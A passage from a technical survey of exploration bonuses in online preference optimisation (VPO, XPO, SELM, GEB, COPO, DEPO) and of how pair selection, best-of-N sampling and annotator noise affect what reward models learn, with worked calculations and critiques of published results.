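XPO's stated algorithm pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, which also serves as the anchor. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. In their experiments, however, they drew both from the current policy and computed the bonus on the collected pairs. The bonus weight was $10^{-5}$ in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. A zero weight makes sense in the last round because no data collection follows, so a bonus would affect only the deployed policy.

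SELM also takes its new response from what the paper calls the reference policy, but it replaces that policy with the newly trained one after every round, so in this report's terms it is the current policy. A ranker compares the new response with the dataset's chosen and rejected answers and keeps the best and worst of the three. If the new response ranks in the middle, the original pair stays unchanged. This would happen for a third of the prompts if all rankings were equally likely.

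| Method | Anchor in the language-model experiments | Stated source of the two responses | Source in the language-model experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Rejected responses | Both from the current policy | Both from the current policy, or best and worst of one new response and two from a dataset |
| XPO | Responses in the collected pairs | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | Both from the current policy |
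| SELM | Responses from the latest policy before the update | Best and worst of one new response and two from a dataset | Same |

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPO samples its data using a bonus derived from a calibrated policy, but in VPO that policy appears only in the loss.

None of these experiments used a separate exploring policy. The starting model generates the first round's responses, so the bonus can't affect them. In later rounds, the current policy is the one trained with the bonus, and two responses sampled from it form an on-policy pair. So the bonus can change the data only by changing the policy that developers are also trying to improve.

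The reported gains over DPO are small. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers. After three rounds, VPO scored 22.15% and DPO 22.19%. On MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark scored out of ten, VPO did better, with 7.61 to DPO's 7.46. XPO scored 29.35% on AlpacaEval 2.0 to DPO's 27.33%, but Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points. SELM reportedly raised the Zephyr-7B model's win rate by 16.24 points. Ordinary iterative DPO raised it by 14.18 points, from 8.01% to 22.19%, so the bonus accounts for about two points of SELM's gain.

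VPO's summarisation runs showed more of an effect. The win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than with DPO, and the fluctuations grew with the bonus weight. By the end of training, VPO beat DPO in direct comparisons, with a wider margin at the larger of the two bonus weights. Mei and colleagues conjecture that the policy was collecting more unexplored data, which delayed learning at first and later improved coverage, but they did not measure the coverage of the pairs.

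### Towards uncertain responses or away from familiar ones

A simple policy shows what the bonus rewards. Give every response its own adjustable number, called a logit, and let its probability be proportional to the exponential of that number. The gradient of the anchored bonus with respect to the logit of response $y$ is then

$$\beta\big(\pi(y)-\pi_a(y)\big).$$

Training on the bonus raises the probability of responses that the policy already gives more often than the anchor does, and lowers the probability of the others. The formula does not include the number of labels a response has received. When the policy equals the anchor, the gradient is zero for every response.

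Suppose the anchor and the starting policy both give three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and no comparison has included the third. If the second response beats the first, DPO lowers the first logit and raises the second by the same amount. After each shifts by 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.775, 0.211 and 0.014. The third response is more likely only because the first response's probability fell so much. The bonus now raises the third logit too, but its gradient on the second logit is 29 times as large.

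If the first response wins instead, the same shift gives 0.958, 0.035 and 0.006. The third response's probability has fallen below its anchor, so the bonus lowers it further, even though nobody has judged that response. A policy that gave the third response a very high probability would have a larger bonus, but gradient steps from this point reduce that probability. Xie and colleagues note that the optimistic term generally makes the objective non-convex, so training can settle far from the best solution.

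The first case can still lead to the intended exploration. The comparison loss limits how far the second response can rise above the first. No label limits the third response, so a long optimisation could eventually make it common. In a real language model, the outcome also depends on which unlabelled responses share features with the winners.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the pressure is selective. Their gradient lowers each of the policy's responses with a weight of $\exp(-\hat r/\beta)$, where $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the reward implied by the policy, so responses with a low implied reward lose the most. They contrast this with DPO, which they say favours unseen text indiscriminately. Their evidence is the identity

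$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Any training that changes the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses. But with the reference policy as anchor, the bonus increases this same divergence. If it also steers the policy towards better responses, the implied reward must already rank the unlabelled ones correctly, and the purpose of collecting more labels was to correct that ranking.

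### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues propose a formal test for whether a bonus $B$ is optimistic. Let $\pi_s$ be the mixture of policies that produced the data so far. The test requires

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\pi_s(y\mid x)}\left(\frac{\partial B}{\partial\pi(y\mid x)}\right)<0.$$

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up a response's probability, and the condition requires this push to be weaker for responses that earlier policies gave more often. In practice, Li and colleagues replace $\pi_s$ with the reference policy. The test uses rarity instead of an estimate of uncertainty, although a rare response can closely resemble responses that people have already compared.

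The bare bonus fails the test under the KL penalty because it exerts no pressure at all. Li and colleagues then consider penalties of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$, where $f$ belongs to the family of $\alpha$-divergences:

$$f(u)=\frac{u^\alpha-\alpha u-(1-\alpha)}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}.$$

The usual KL penalty is the limit $\alpha\to1$. The limit $\alpha\to0$ gives the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, and $\alpha=0.5$ gives the Hellinger distance. With $u=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the reward written as $\beta f'(u)$, the bare bonus becomes

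$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u f'(u)-f(u)\big],$$

and its upward pressure on a response is proportional to $(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)^{1-\alpha}$. For $\alpha<1$ this is stronger for familiar responses, the reverse of what the test requires. For the forward KL divergence the bonus is just $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$ up to constants, which is largest when the policy equals the reference. This result depends on writing the reward as exactly $\beta f'(u)$. If the reward can also include a free constant, the bonus is again indifferent between policies, as it was under KL.

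Li and colleagues extend the claim to every divergence for which $xf''(x)$ is monotone, and say that the bonus then drives the policy to match the reference. In their proof, they find the point where the gradient is zero but do not check that it is a maximum. It is a maximum when $xf''(x)$ decreases. For the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, which they give as an example, $xf''(x)$ increases and the bonus is proportional to $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[u^2]-1$. This bonus is smallest when the policy equals the reference, so it would drive the policy away from the reference.

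Li and colleagues' repair, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), keeps the formula $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[uf'(u)-f(u)]$ but lets $u$ be a different function of the policy. If $u$ depends only on $\pi$, it must decrease as $\pi$ rises and stay above $\alpha$. Under the KL penalty, the expression in brackets simplifies to $u-1$, so maximising the bonus means maximising the average of $u$ over the reference policy's responses. They test three choices of $u$, which under this penalty amount to maximising the average of $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ or $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$.

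Choosing $u=1-\log\pi$ gives $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi]$, the term that SELM and XPO use. Weighting the logarithm by $\pi_a/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ averages it over the anchor instead of the reference policy, which gives VPO's term. Li and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods work because their implementations depart from the bare bonus. SELM subtracts the reference policy's average reward. VPO's theory assumes an anchor with zero average reward, but its implementation substitutes rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. XPO's derivation relies on the logarithm in the KL penalty, so it doesn't extend to other divergences.

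Passing the test does not guarantee exploration. The derivative varies the reference probability while holding the policy's probability fixed, but the two are equal at the start of training. The upward pressure of SELM and XPO's term, $-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$, is then $-1$ for every response, so the term does not change the probabilities. The $1/\pi$ version is worse. With the three earlier responses, at probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, its exact gradient raises the logit of the most common response and lowers the rarest response's logit the most. The $-\pi$ version shifts probability away from the common response, but its gradient on the second response's logit is about eight times that on the third's.

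Actual training differs from this calculation because unsampled responses contribute nothing to the estimated average. The bonus lowers the probability of the sampled responses, which raises the probability of others. This probably explains why all three versions, including $1/\pi$, found the rare best action in the 1,000-action simulation. Li and colleagues also compute the bonus only on rejected responses, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones. Under KL, this raised the win rate of the $-\pi$ version from 79.78% to 81.00% on the Mistral model. They justify the restriction by saying that rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. If that were so, the bonus would make rare responses even rarer, because it lowers the probability of the responses it is computed on.

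### What the General Exploratory Bonus changed

Li and colleagues ran all the methods in the same three-round pipeline, with a reward model as the labeller. They drew 64 answers to each held-out prompt and measured how often the trained policy beat the model it started from. The table gives these win rates, in per cent, under the KL penalty.

| Training objective | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
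|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB with $\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 79.71 | 74.98 |

None of the three earlier methods beat DPO on both Mistral and Llama, but all the new versions did, by 1.2 to 2.6 points. A baseline with the bare bonus scored exactly the same as DPO under KL, as the theory predicts. Under the Hellinger penalty, that baseline scored 1.2 points below DPO on Mistral and 2.9 below on Llama, while the best new version gained 3.0 and 2.2 points. Under forward KL, the best new version gained about 1.6 points on each model.

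Over five repeated runs, the best average gain under the KL penalty was 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.7 on Llama. Of the 18 comparisons with DPO across models, penalties and versions, 13 had a p-value below 0.05, without correction for multiple tests. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues also tried several bonus weights for the new versions and reported the best result, which gave those versions a tuning advantage. Performance did not drop when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main loss. Larger bonuses lowered it, and smaller ones left the DPO result unchanged.

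The gains on other tests were similar in size but less consistent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the Llama model scored 25.72% with DPO and between 24.90% and 28.27% with the new versions under KL. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, DPO scored 67.6% and the new versions scored between 68.4% and 71.0%.

The direct evidence that the data moved is a plot of $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the responses sampled in the last round. All three versions produced more responses with a low reference probability than DPO. The paper gives no average shift or KL divergence to compare with the distances in the previous section. Its other measure is distinct-$n$, the share of $n$-word sequences in the sampled text that are distinct. Distinct-4 was 0.8418 for DPO and 0.8420, 0.8448 and 0.8447 for the new versions. Responses from the $-\pi$ version had slightly less varied two- and three-word sequences than those from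 DPO. These counts can miss a new kind of solution written in ordinary phrases, but they show no sign of a large change in wording.

GPT-4 also rated the responses' coherence from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (nonsense). With KL regularization, DPO averaged 1.24 and the new versions averaged 1.08 to 1.32, so the responses with lower reference probability were about as coherent as DPO's.

The bonus helped more on mathematics prompts that the model often failed. Li and colleagues started with about 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts. They trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, which a program checked. They counted a test problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The share solved on OlympiadBench rose from 57.78% with DPO to between 64.59% and 65.78% with the bonus. It rose from 23.23% to between 28.23% and 29.48% on AIME 2025,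 and from 89.80% to about 93% on MATH-500.

This fits the idea that exploration helps when good answers are rare, but two failed attempts are weak evidence of rarity. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will still fail two attempts in a row 49% of the time. Every training pair also needed a correct answer, so the model must have solved each problem used in training at least once. The experiment therefore shows a benefit for uncommon answers but provides little evidence about off-support ones.

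### Bonuses computed from the collected data

A bonus can also depend on which responses the data already contain. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) introduces COPO, which adds an upper-confidence bonus based on visit counts. In the standard form of count-based exploration, the bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of earlier visits, so the bonus after 100 visits is a tenth of the bonus after one. Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so COPO uses a small module to estimate a *pseudo-count* in place of $N$.

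COPO outperformed other online methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and a set of academic benchmarks. These benchmarks test the final policy, so they don't show how much the sampled responses changed. According to the paper, the fixed set of prompts limits which prompt-response combinations COPO can reach, and developers must set the strength of exploration by hand, although the best value may change between rounds.

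DEPO, the 2026 method of Zhang, Tang and colleagues, returns to the uncertainty norm from the earlier sections. It represents each response by the average of a frozen language model's last-layer activations, compressed to 512 numbers. The uncertainty term for a pair is that norm times a scale factor, $b=\gamma\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. DEPO then adds to the DPO objective, which it maximises, a weighted sum over past comparisons of

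$$\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b\Big),$$

where $y'$ is the second response of the pair. As printed, this term rewards a higher probability for a response that the policy has already sampled, whereas the bonuses in VPO and XPO lower the probability of such responses. Its stated purpose is to stop the policy from giving up too early on responses that have received few comparisons.

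The formula serves this purpose only for some responses. The slope of $\sigma$ is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides, so adding $b$ strengthens the upward pressure on a response that training has already made much less likely, and slightly weakens it on one whose probability has not changed. The effect is also small at the paper's settings. Zhang, Tang and colleagues choose $\gamma$ so that $b$ is about 0.02 for a pair of median uncertainty, which raises the pressure on a response whose implied reward has fallen to $-2$ by only about 1.5%. They rescale $\gamma$ by the median in every round, so the typical $b$ doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, although the theoretical uncertainty does.

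In the experiments, both responses came from the current policy by default, and a reward model supplied the labels. After three rounds, DEPO scored 41.56% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 40.13% for POPO (an earlier method with a similar bonus but no $b$), 38.23% for XPO and 36.14% for DPO. When the training reward model judged responses to prompts like those used in training, the win rates were 74.1% for DEPO, 73.2% for POPO and 72.5% for DPO. When it judged responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, doubling the bonus weight reduced DEPO's win rate from 92.8% to 89.6%, below DPO's 91.2%.

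DEPO's lead was larger in programming. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on LiveCodeBench problems and labeled whichever program passed more tests as preferred. On held-out problems rated easy, DEPO solved 62.5% at the first attempt, while the other three methods solved 57.6% to 58.4%. On medium problems it solved 18.8% against 14.5% to 15.2%, and on hard ones 9.7% against 8.7% to 9.4%. The printed uncertainty term has so little influence at median uncertainty that it seems unlikely to produce a four-point lead over POPO on its own.

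Zhang, Tang and colleagues also measured the collected pairs themselves, which the other papers rarely do. They report the effective dimension of the feature differences as a share of the full dimension, where 100% means the differences spread equally in all directions. The share is 73% for DPO, 75% for XPO, 77% for POPO and 81% for DEPO. They also report that the ten most prominent directions contain 69% of the variation for DPO and 59% for DEPO. Both measures indicate broader coverage for DEPO than for DPO, but they can't both be right under the stated definitions. If ten directions contain 69% of the variation for DPO, its effective dimension is at most 21 out of 512, or about 4%, not the reported 73%.

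In a final comparison, Zhang, Tang and colleagues replaced the default pairs with one response from the previous round's policy and one from the reference policy. After three rounds, the average reward on the AlpacaEval prompts was $-2.63$, compared with 0.21 for the default pairs, and the win rate was 91.7%, compared with 92.5%. They suggest that comparisons with the reference policy are often too easy to be informative. But they changed the source of both responses at once, so part of the loss may come from using an older policy for the first one.

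## How much a comparison teaches when one response is unusual

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=w^\top\phi(x,y)$, the first response of a pair wins with probability $p=\sigma(w^\top\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Let $h$ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is $h\log p+(1-h)\log(1-p)$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is $(h-p)\Delta$. At the true weights this gradient averages zero, and its covariance is the *Fisher information* of the comparison:

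$$\mathcal I=p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

Information adds up over comparisons. With many labels, the inverse of the total information approximates the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights. If two responses differ by $d$ in some feature and the other weights are known, comparing them adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the information about that feature's weight.

An exploring response usually differs more from the exploiting response, which raises $d^2$. But if it is also much better or much worse, labellers will nearly always pick the same response, so $p(1-p)$ approaches zero. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result reveals little about either player's ability.

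| Pair | Feature difference $d$ | Reward gap | $p(1-p)$ | Information | Standard error of the weight after 100 such labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Exploratory, moderate gap | 3 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Exploratory, wide gap | 3 | 5 | 0.0066 | 0.06 | 0.41 |

The exploratory pair provides as much information as nearly four on-policy pairs at a gap of 2, but only about a quarter as much as one on-policy pair at a gap of 5. The two kinds of pair are equally informative at a gap of about 3.5, where the better response wins 97% of the time.

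The reward gap depends on the feature difference. If the responses differ in only one feature, the gap is the weight times the difference, and the information peaks at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. Beyond that point, a more unusual response provides less information. If the responses differ in several features, the effects on reward can offset each other. For example, a geometric proof might be more elegant than the usual algebraic one but skip a step, so that labellers are evenly split. With $d=3$ and a gap of 0, the information is 2.25, nine times that of the on-policy pair. However, one such label only provides information about the combined effect of elegance and completeness, so estimating their separate weights requires other pairs.

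The matrix $\Sigma$ that Xiong and colleagues use to choose exploratory responses leaves out $p(1-p)$. The earlier 99 comparisons between responses that differed by one unit of length have a total information of 24.8 if the reward gap was 0 and 0.66 if it was 5, but $\Sigma$ is the same in both cases.

### Choosing pairs before the gap is known

Developers have to choose a pair before they know its gap. Suppose one exploratory response in ten is as good as the usual answer and the other nine are 5 points worse, all with $d=3$. The average information per pair is 0.28, slightly more than an on-policy pair provides, and four-fifths of it comes from the one good response in ten.

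Shen and colleagues tested several rules for choosing which pairs to label. One picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, regardless of their features. Another uses only the features and picks pairs with varied feature differences. A third picks pairs with the largest predicted reward gap, much as Dong and colleagues pair the best of several samples with the worst. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimal design, which accounts for both probabilities and features by maximising the determinant of the batch's total information matrix.

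Each round of the experiment drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. An existing reward model then labeled the 125 to 1,000 pairs that each rule chose. The experiment was run with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The D-optimal rule and a variant that also counts earlier labels produced reward models that ranked held-out responses better than those from the other rules, with less variation between runs. This supports balancing the two factors, but the experiment didn't test off-support responses because all the candidates were ordinary samples.

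The rule may also work less well on unusual responses, because it takes $p$ from the current reward model. If that model predicts a reward gap of 5 between a geometric proof and the usual answer when the two are equally good, the rule scores the pair 0.06 instead of 2.25 and will probably skip it.

Fisher information measures how precisely the labels determine the reward gap between two responses, and this precision is low when the gap is wide. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) bounds the error in the gap by the error in the predicted probability divided by roughly $p(1-p)$, and recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. For example, an error of half a percentage point in the probability changes a gap of 0 by only 0.02, but it can change a gap of 5 to anything from 4.4 to 6.4.

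However, ranking two responses requires only the sign of the gap between their rewards. At a gap of 5, a single label gives the right order 99.3% of the time, so a pair can be very easy to rank even if it is nearly useless for measuring rewards.

### Margin and connectivity

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses ranking accuracy with two quantities. One is the *margin* of a pair of responses, which is the difference between their scores under the reward function that the model is meant to learn. The fitted model ranks the pair correctly whenever its error in that difference is smaller than the margin.

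*Connectivity* limits the error. If $P$ is the distribution of training pairs, $Q$ the distribution of test pairs, and $\Delta_f$ the score difference that a reward model $f$ assigns to a pair, then

$$\lambda(P,Q)=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb E_P\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_Q\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}.$$

Connectivity inverts the ratio behind the uncertainty norm and uses a distribution of test pairs instead of one new pair. At zero connectivity, two models can agree on every training pair and still disagree on the test pairs, and no number of labels on the training pairs can show which model is right. In the linear case, connectivity to all possible pairs is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, so it measures how well the data cover the direction they cover worst.

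In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses from almost always very bad to almost always very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high, as expected of a worst-case measure.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

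| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but gives higher accuracy than the two datasets that emphasise safety, which fits its higher connectivity. However, accuracy doesn't always rise with connectivity. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. UltraFeedback also has the advantage of matching the test data.

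### The reward that best-of-$N$ pairs teach

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) then applied their framework to a common way of building pairs in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They assume that the labeller always picks the response with the highest true reward among $N$ samples as the chosen one. As the earlier section showed, best-of-$N$ sampling can't bring in responses the policy almost never gives, but it does change which responses labellers compare.

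The simplest case draws the rejected response separately from the same policy $\pi$. As before, $\pi^{(N)}$ is the distribution of the best of $N$ samples. When $y$ and $y'$ appear together, $y$ is the chosen one with probability

$$\frac{\pi^{(N)}(y)\,\pi(y')}{\pi^{(N)}(y)\,\pi(y')+\pi^{(N)}(y')\,\pi(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^{(N)}(y)}{\pi(y)}-\log\frac{\pi^{(N)}(y')}{\pi(y')}\right).$$

This is exactly a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is $\log(\pi^{(N)}/\pi)$, the log of how over-represented a response is among the winners. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of $N$ samples, the worst-of-$N$ distribution replaces $\pi$ in the denominator. Pukdee and colleagues prove that both rewards rank all responses in the same order as the true reward.

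However, neither reward recovers the size of the true reward gaps. $F(y)$ is again the share of the policy's samples that score no higher than $y$. When each response is improbable, as with long texts, the first reward is close to $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant, and the second is close to $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$. Both depend only on how a response ranks among the policy's samples. The table gives the resulting margins.

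| Percentiles of the two responses | Ordinary rejected response, $N=4$ | Same, $N=16$ | Worst-of-$N$ rejected response, $N=4$ | Same, $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th and 20th | 2.1 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| 45th and 55th | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 80th and 90th | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

All margins grow with $N$. With ordinary rejected responses, the margin between two good responses is about a sixth of the margin between two poor ones. Using the worst response as the rejected one removes this imbalance, and the smallest margins are then between middling responses.

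In practice, developers usually choose the best of $N$ sampled responses and reject either the worst or a random one of the others. The chosen response always has the higher true reward, so widening the gaps between scores always improves the fit, and no finite scores are optimal. If the scores have a fixed limit, the fitted reward approaches the formulas above as $N$ grows. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is random and exponentially when it is the worst.

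### Why a larger $N$ leaves gaps in the middle

As $N$ increases, the chosen responses cluster near the top, so labellers rarely compare two middling ones. With ordinary pairs, both responses fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles 25% of the time. This drops to 0.5% when the best of 16 samples is compared with a separate ordinary sample. It drops to about one in 65,000 when the best and worst of the same 16 samples are compared, because all 16 would have to fall in that range.

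In the limit, best-versus-worst pairs repeat one comparison, while pairs with an ordinary rejected response compare the best response with every other. Two middling responses can then be ranked indirectly by how they compare with the best one. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on connectivity that falls exponentially with $N$. For ordinary rejected responses, their upper bound also contains a term that does not shrink, so connectivity need not vanish.

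Because of this trade-off, they advise developers to use a larger $N$ when labels are scarce, since estimation errors are then large and wide margins protect the ranking from them. A smaller $N$ leaves more of the budget for additional pairs when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main cost.

The advice for scarce labels depends on how much effort people need to find the best of $N$ responses. A knockout tournament takes $N-1$ pairwise comparisons, or 15 for $N=16$. Pukdee and colleagues write that it needs at most $\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$, but that is the number of rounds. A large $N$ still makes sense if people can pick the best of 16 images at a glance, but if they have to read long answers two at a time, the effort of finding the best of 16 would yield 15 labelled pairs.

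In the synthetic experiment, which used 16 items and a small neural network, larger $N$ gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, $N=2$ was at least as accurate as every larger $N$, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$.

The first half of the pattern held with real text. Pukdee and colleagues generated answers to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled them with the Skywork-Reward-V2 model, and trained a linear reward model on fixed features. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, using a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses (32,768 against 16,384). But smaller $N$ never overtook larger $N$, even with many pairs. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs don't cover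 all responses evenly. Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs when data were scarce and performed about the same when data were plentiful.

### Putting responses between the ones that matter

The formula $(N-1)\log F$ also implies that the margin between two responses depends on how many of the policy's samples fall between them. With $N=4$ and ordinary rejected responses, a mediocre answer at the 50th percentile and a better one at the 55th have a margin of 0.29. If the developers change the sampling so that the two sit at the 40th and 70th percentiles, the margin rises to 1.68. Pukdee and colleagues call the probability between two responses the *between mass*, and recommend placing it between the responses it is most important for the reward model to tell apart.

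By this reasoning, a mediocre exploratory response can be useful even if nobody would want the deployed policy to give it. But the share of samples that fall between the two responses (the between mass) doesn't by itself determine the margin. The between mass is 10% in every row of the percentile table, yet the margins differ by a factor of six when the rejected response is an ordinary sample.

To test the principle, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often the policy's samples from a given band of reward scores entered the candidate set. Each band covered 30 percentiles, and their sampling procedure raised its share of the candidates from 30% to 68% or lowered it to 8%. Raising the share to 68% moves the distribution only about 0.31 nats from the original, so these shifts are mild compared with those of many exploring policies. For each variant, they trained reward models on 512 best-versus-random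 pairs with $N=4$ and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

- On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding responses from the bottom 30% helped most. Adding responses from the top 30% hurt substantially, and removing low-scoring ones also hurt.
- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing responses from the middle band helped and adding top-scoring ones hurt.
- On UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, adding responses from the bands centred on the 30th, 50th and 85th percentiles lowered accuracy. Removing responses from the same region raised it.

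The safety result is the clearest case of poor responses improving a reward model. It is consistent with the principle, since low-scoring responses can fill the gap between harmful and acceptable ones. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the test pairs contain poor responses and training on more of them helps the reward model.

Pukdee and colleagues point out that most of the policy's answers on GSM8K already scored about 25, close to the average for the correct answers in the test pairs, while the wrong answers averaged about 15. A middling answer from this policy was therefore already good by the test's standard. This plausibly explains the result, even though the principle might seem to favour adding middling answers. It also means that developers need to know the score distributions of both the policy's answers and the test answers before they can tell which responses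 to add.

### Label noise on unusual responses

A reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, so the labels contained no human error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, human labels become more consistent as the reward gap widens, whatever the responses look like. Unusual responses could be an exception. For example, a labeller who can't follow a geometric proof may pick at random, however good the proof is.

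Suppose that 20% of the labels on exploratory pairs are coin tosses and the rest follow the model. The better response then wins with probability $q=0.8p+0.1$, and the information becomes

$$\frac{0.64\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}\,d^2.$$

For the exploratory pair with a gap of 2, the information falls from 0.94 to 0.40, which is still more than the 0.25 of a noise-free on-policy pair. For the pair with a gap of 5, it falls from 0.06 to 0.003. The size of a wide gap can be estimated only from how rarely the worse response wins, and random labels obscure those rare wins. A reward model that ignores the noise would also estimate the gap as 2.1 instead of 5, because the better response would win only 89% of the time.

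Some measurements support the assumption that wide gaps produce consistent labels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people judge each pair and rate how strongly they prefer one response. The analysis compares one annotator's choice with the choice of the others. They agreed 96.35% of the time when the others reported weak preferences and 100% of the time when the others reported moderate or strong ones. These figures overstate ordinary agreement because the analysis includes only cases where the others all preferred the same response.

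People are less consistent in other tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. They were more consistent on pairs that a language model had scored far apart.

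Agreement between annotators also depends on response quality. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators each scored Korean responses from 1 to 5, and they agreed most on the lowest scores and progressively less towards the highest. If this carries over to comparisons, labels will be reliable for plainly bad exploratory responses and noisier for promising ones. The comparisons with plainly bad responses, however, teach little about how much worse those responses are.

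Experts have this problem too. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written to three standards of quality. The lawyers preferred the document written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time and agreed with the majority of their colleagues 66.2% of the time. In a follow-up with 300 comparisons, the researchers reversed which document was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length, although they note that good legal work may need more words. Labellers who rely on length in this way could underrate a short, unfamiliar proof.

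A reward model's scores don't reliably show which labels are doubtful. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models score two responses about as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree, even after training on every annotator's label.

No published study appears to measure annotator agreement on exploratory pairs, or to compare it with agreement on on-policy pairs with the same reward gap. Doing so would require a dataset that records each annotator's vote and the policy that generated each response. Even individual votes are rarely available, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), which had to exclude the HelpSteer2 dataset because it lacked them. It did find them in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. Only 27.6% of those pairs had agreement both between the two crowdworkers and between the two experts.

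## Reward-model accuracy and calibration on the policy's own responses

Random label noise averages out as comparisons accumulate. The reward function the fit converges to then depends on whether the reward model can represent the true reward.

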